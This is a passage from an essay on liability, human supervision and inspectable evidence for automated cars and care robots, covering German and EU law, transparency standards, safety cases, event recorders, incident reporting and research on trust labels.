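In Germany the keeper of a vehicle, usually its owner or operator, is liable for the harm it causes even if nobody was at fault. A software failure does not normally remove that liability. Parliament's research service explains that victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer without proving whether the driver, the software or the manufacturer was to blame. Britain has a similar rule for self-driving cars, under which the insurer pays the victim and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible.

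Quick payment is good for victims, but it can keep courts from examining the weights, because the victim doesn't need to ask why the car swerved and the insurer may settle privately with the manufacturer. In 2017 Germany's upper house recommended extending liability without fault to manufacturers of automated cars. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, the Bundestag declined, but it doubled the maximum compensation to €10 million for injuries and €2 million for property.

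Manufacturers remain liable for defective products. The German commission compared automated cars with airbags. A death caused by a faulty airbag is still a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect of it to prevent the death. From December 2026 a new EU directive makes explicit that software is a product. It also gives an injured person a realistic way to see the numbers, because if a manufacturer refuses a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise.

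Liability could also distort the weights. Courts often base compensation for a death partly on lost earnings. If a young banker's family could claim £1.2 million and a pensioner's family £200,000, a car programmed to minimise its owner's legal costs would count the banker six times as heavily, even though nobody had chosen to value people by income. A ban on using personal features prevents this, whereas higher damages alone could make it worse.

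German law also requires each driverless car to have a human who can answer for it. This "technical supervisor" watches for alerts, approves unusual manoeuvres and can switch the system off. The government insisted on an individual because a company's internal organisation might interfere with these duties. Bitkom's *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026), a position paper from the digital industry's association, proposes making companies eligible as well. A company can cover night shifts and sick leave more easily, but its departments could blame one another when something goes wrong. In either case, the supervisor would have no time to approve an emergency swerve.

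### Evidence that outsiders can inspect

The computer scientist Kerstin Eder observes in Fisher and colleagues' volume that trust is subjective, but that designers should be able to demonstrate trustworthiness. Several standards are meant to make that possible.

IEEE 7001, a standard that an engineers' association published in 2021, grades transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. For users, level 1 requires clear written information and level 2 adds interactive training. At level 3, a resident can ask the robot, "Why did you call the nurse?" At level 4, she can ask what it would do if she refused her tablets tomorrow. At level 5, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts its explanations to her.

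A high grade means she can find out a lot about the robot, but she may have good reason to object to what she learns. A robot that openly explained that it gives less weight to refusals from people with dementia could still reach level 4. Transparency can also conflict with easy conversation. Kerstin Fischer, who studies how people talk to robots, warns that social signals such as a friendly greeting lead people to think robots have abilities they lack, but that robots without these signals are tiresome to use.

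If a manufacturer keeps its code secret, inspectors can still monitor the system's inputs and outputs. Andrea Aler Tubella and her colleagues call this a "glass box". They translate a value such as privacy into specific, checkable limits for a given setting, then monitor whether the system stays within them.

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For example, the claim that a nurse will hear about every dangerous missed dose depends on the robot noticing the missed dose, correctly judging it dangerous, and getting a message to the nurse. Each step needs its own evidence, such as trial results, reviewed decisions and network logs. If each step works 99% of the time and failures are independent, about three in 100 dangerous missed doses would go unreported, and someone has to decide whether that is safe enough.

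Preparing a safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people who prepared its safety case assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, treated the work as paperwork, and missed the danger that caused the fire. A robot maker that starts by assuming its robot is safe could make the same mistake.

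Recorders provide evidence after something goes wrong. The German bill requires the keeper of a driverless car to store its position, speed, software version and other data after accidents, near-accidents, unplanned swerves and interventions by the supervisor. Switzerland also requires automated cars to carry a recorder, and its law specifies who may read the data and for what purpose, according to ASTRA, the federal roads office.

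The German list does not include the options the car considered and rejected. Investigators could establish that the car swerved at 43 km/h, but they would need the software to find out whether age had changed its decision. *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield and Jirotka, 2017) proposes a fuller record for robots, including the internal decisions that led to each action. For a numerical reasoner, this record would be short, since the inputs, scores and final number would be enough for anyone to repeat the calculation.

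Incident reports let companies learn from each other's failures. The German commission wanted a public agency to collect the lessons from accidents, and a neutral body to keep a catalogue of dangerous scenarios. But a company that reports every near miss looks worse than one that reports none, which discourages reporting. American aviation reduces this problem by giving pilots limited protection from penalties when they report their own mistakes.

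Few of these tools are compulsory for robots outside the road.

| Evidence | Required by law | Voluntary |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency levels | None | IEEE 7001 |
| Safety case | Germany requires some of the same documents for driverless cars | UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products |
| Recorder | Driverless cars in Germany, automated cars in Switzerland, software-based safety systems in EU machinery from 2027 | Ethical black box |
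| Incident reports | Certain crashes of automated cars in the US, serious incidents with high-risk AI in the EU once those duties apply | Most near misses involving other robots |

### Whether certificates raise trust in the right robots

In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (2023), Scharowski and colleagues surveyed 302 people about AI systems with and without a label showing that an auditor had approved them. The label increased trust and willingness to use the systems, especially when the stakes were high. But *In Seal We Trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) found that seals generally made no difference, and raised trust only among people who trusted the institution that issued them. Trust in a certified robot may therefore depend on trust in its certifier.

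Neither study shows that labels help people tell good systems from bad ones, because neither compared deserved labels with undeserved ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, found that websites with a well-known privacy seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as websites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and the issuer did not check them strictly enough to keep them out. A voluntary seal for care robots could attract untrustworthy manufacturers in the same way.

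Even a strict certifier could vouch for only part of what people want to know. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argues in Fisher and colleagues' volume that certification can justify trust in a process, but not the belief that a robot shares its user's values. The woman with the sleeping tablet could learn from a certificate that engineers had tested her robot properly. But she would need to see how the robot weighs refusals, or be able to change that weight, to know whether it would respect hers.

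Clear liability has not been enough to create demand. Parliament's research service considers Germany's liability law for automated driving among the most modern anywhere, yet early in 2026 Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced that, because of high costs and low demand, they would drop the systems that let drivers look away from the road. Price may explain most of the low demand, so this is weak evidence about trust.

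There is even less evidence for recorders. To test whether they raise trust only when it is deserved, an experimenter could give people either a reliable or an unreliable robot, with or without a recorder whose logs they could read. If recorders work as their supporters hope, adding one would make people rely more on the reliable robot and less on the unreliable one. An equal rise in reliance on both would mean that the recorder reassures people regardless of how reliable the robot is.
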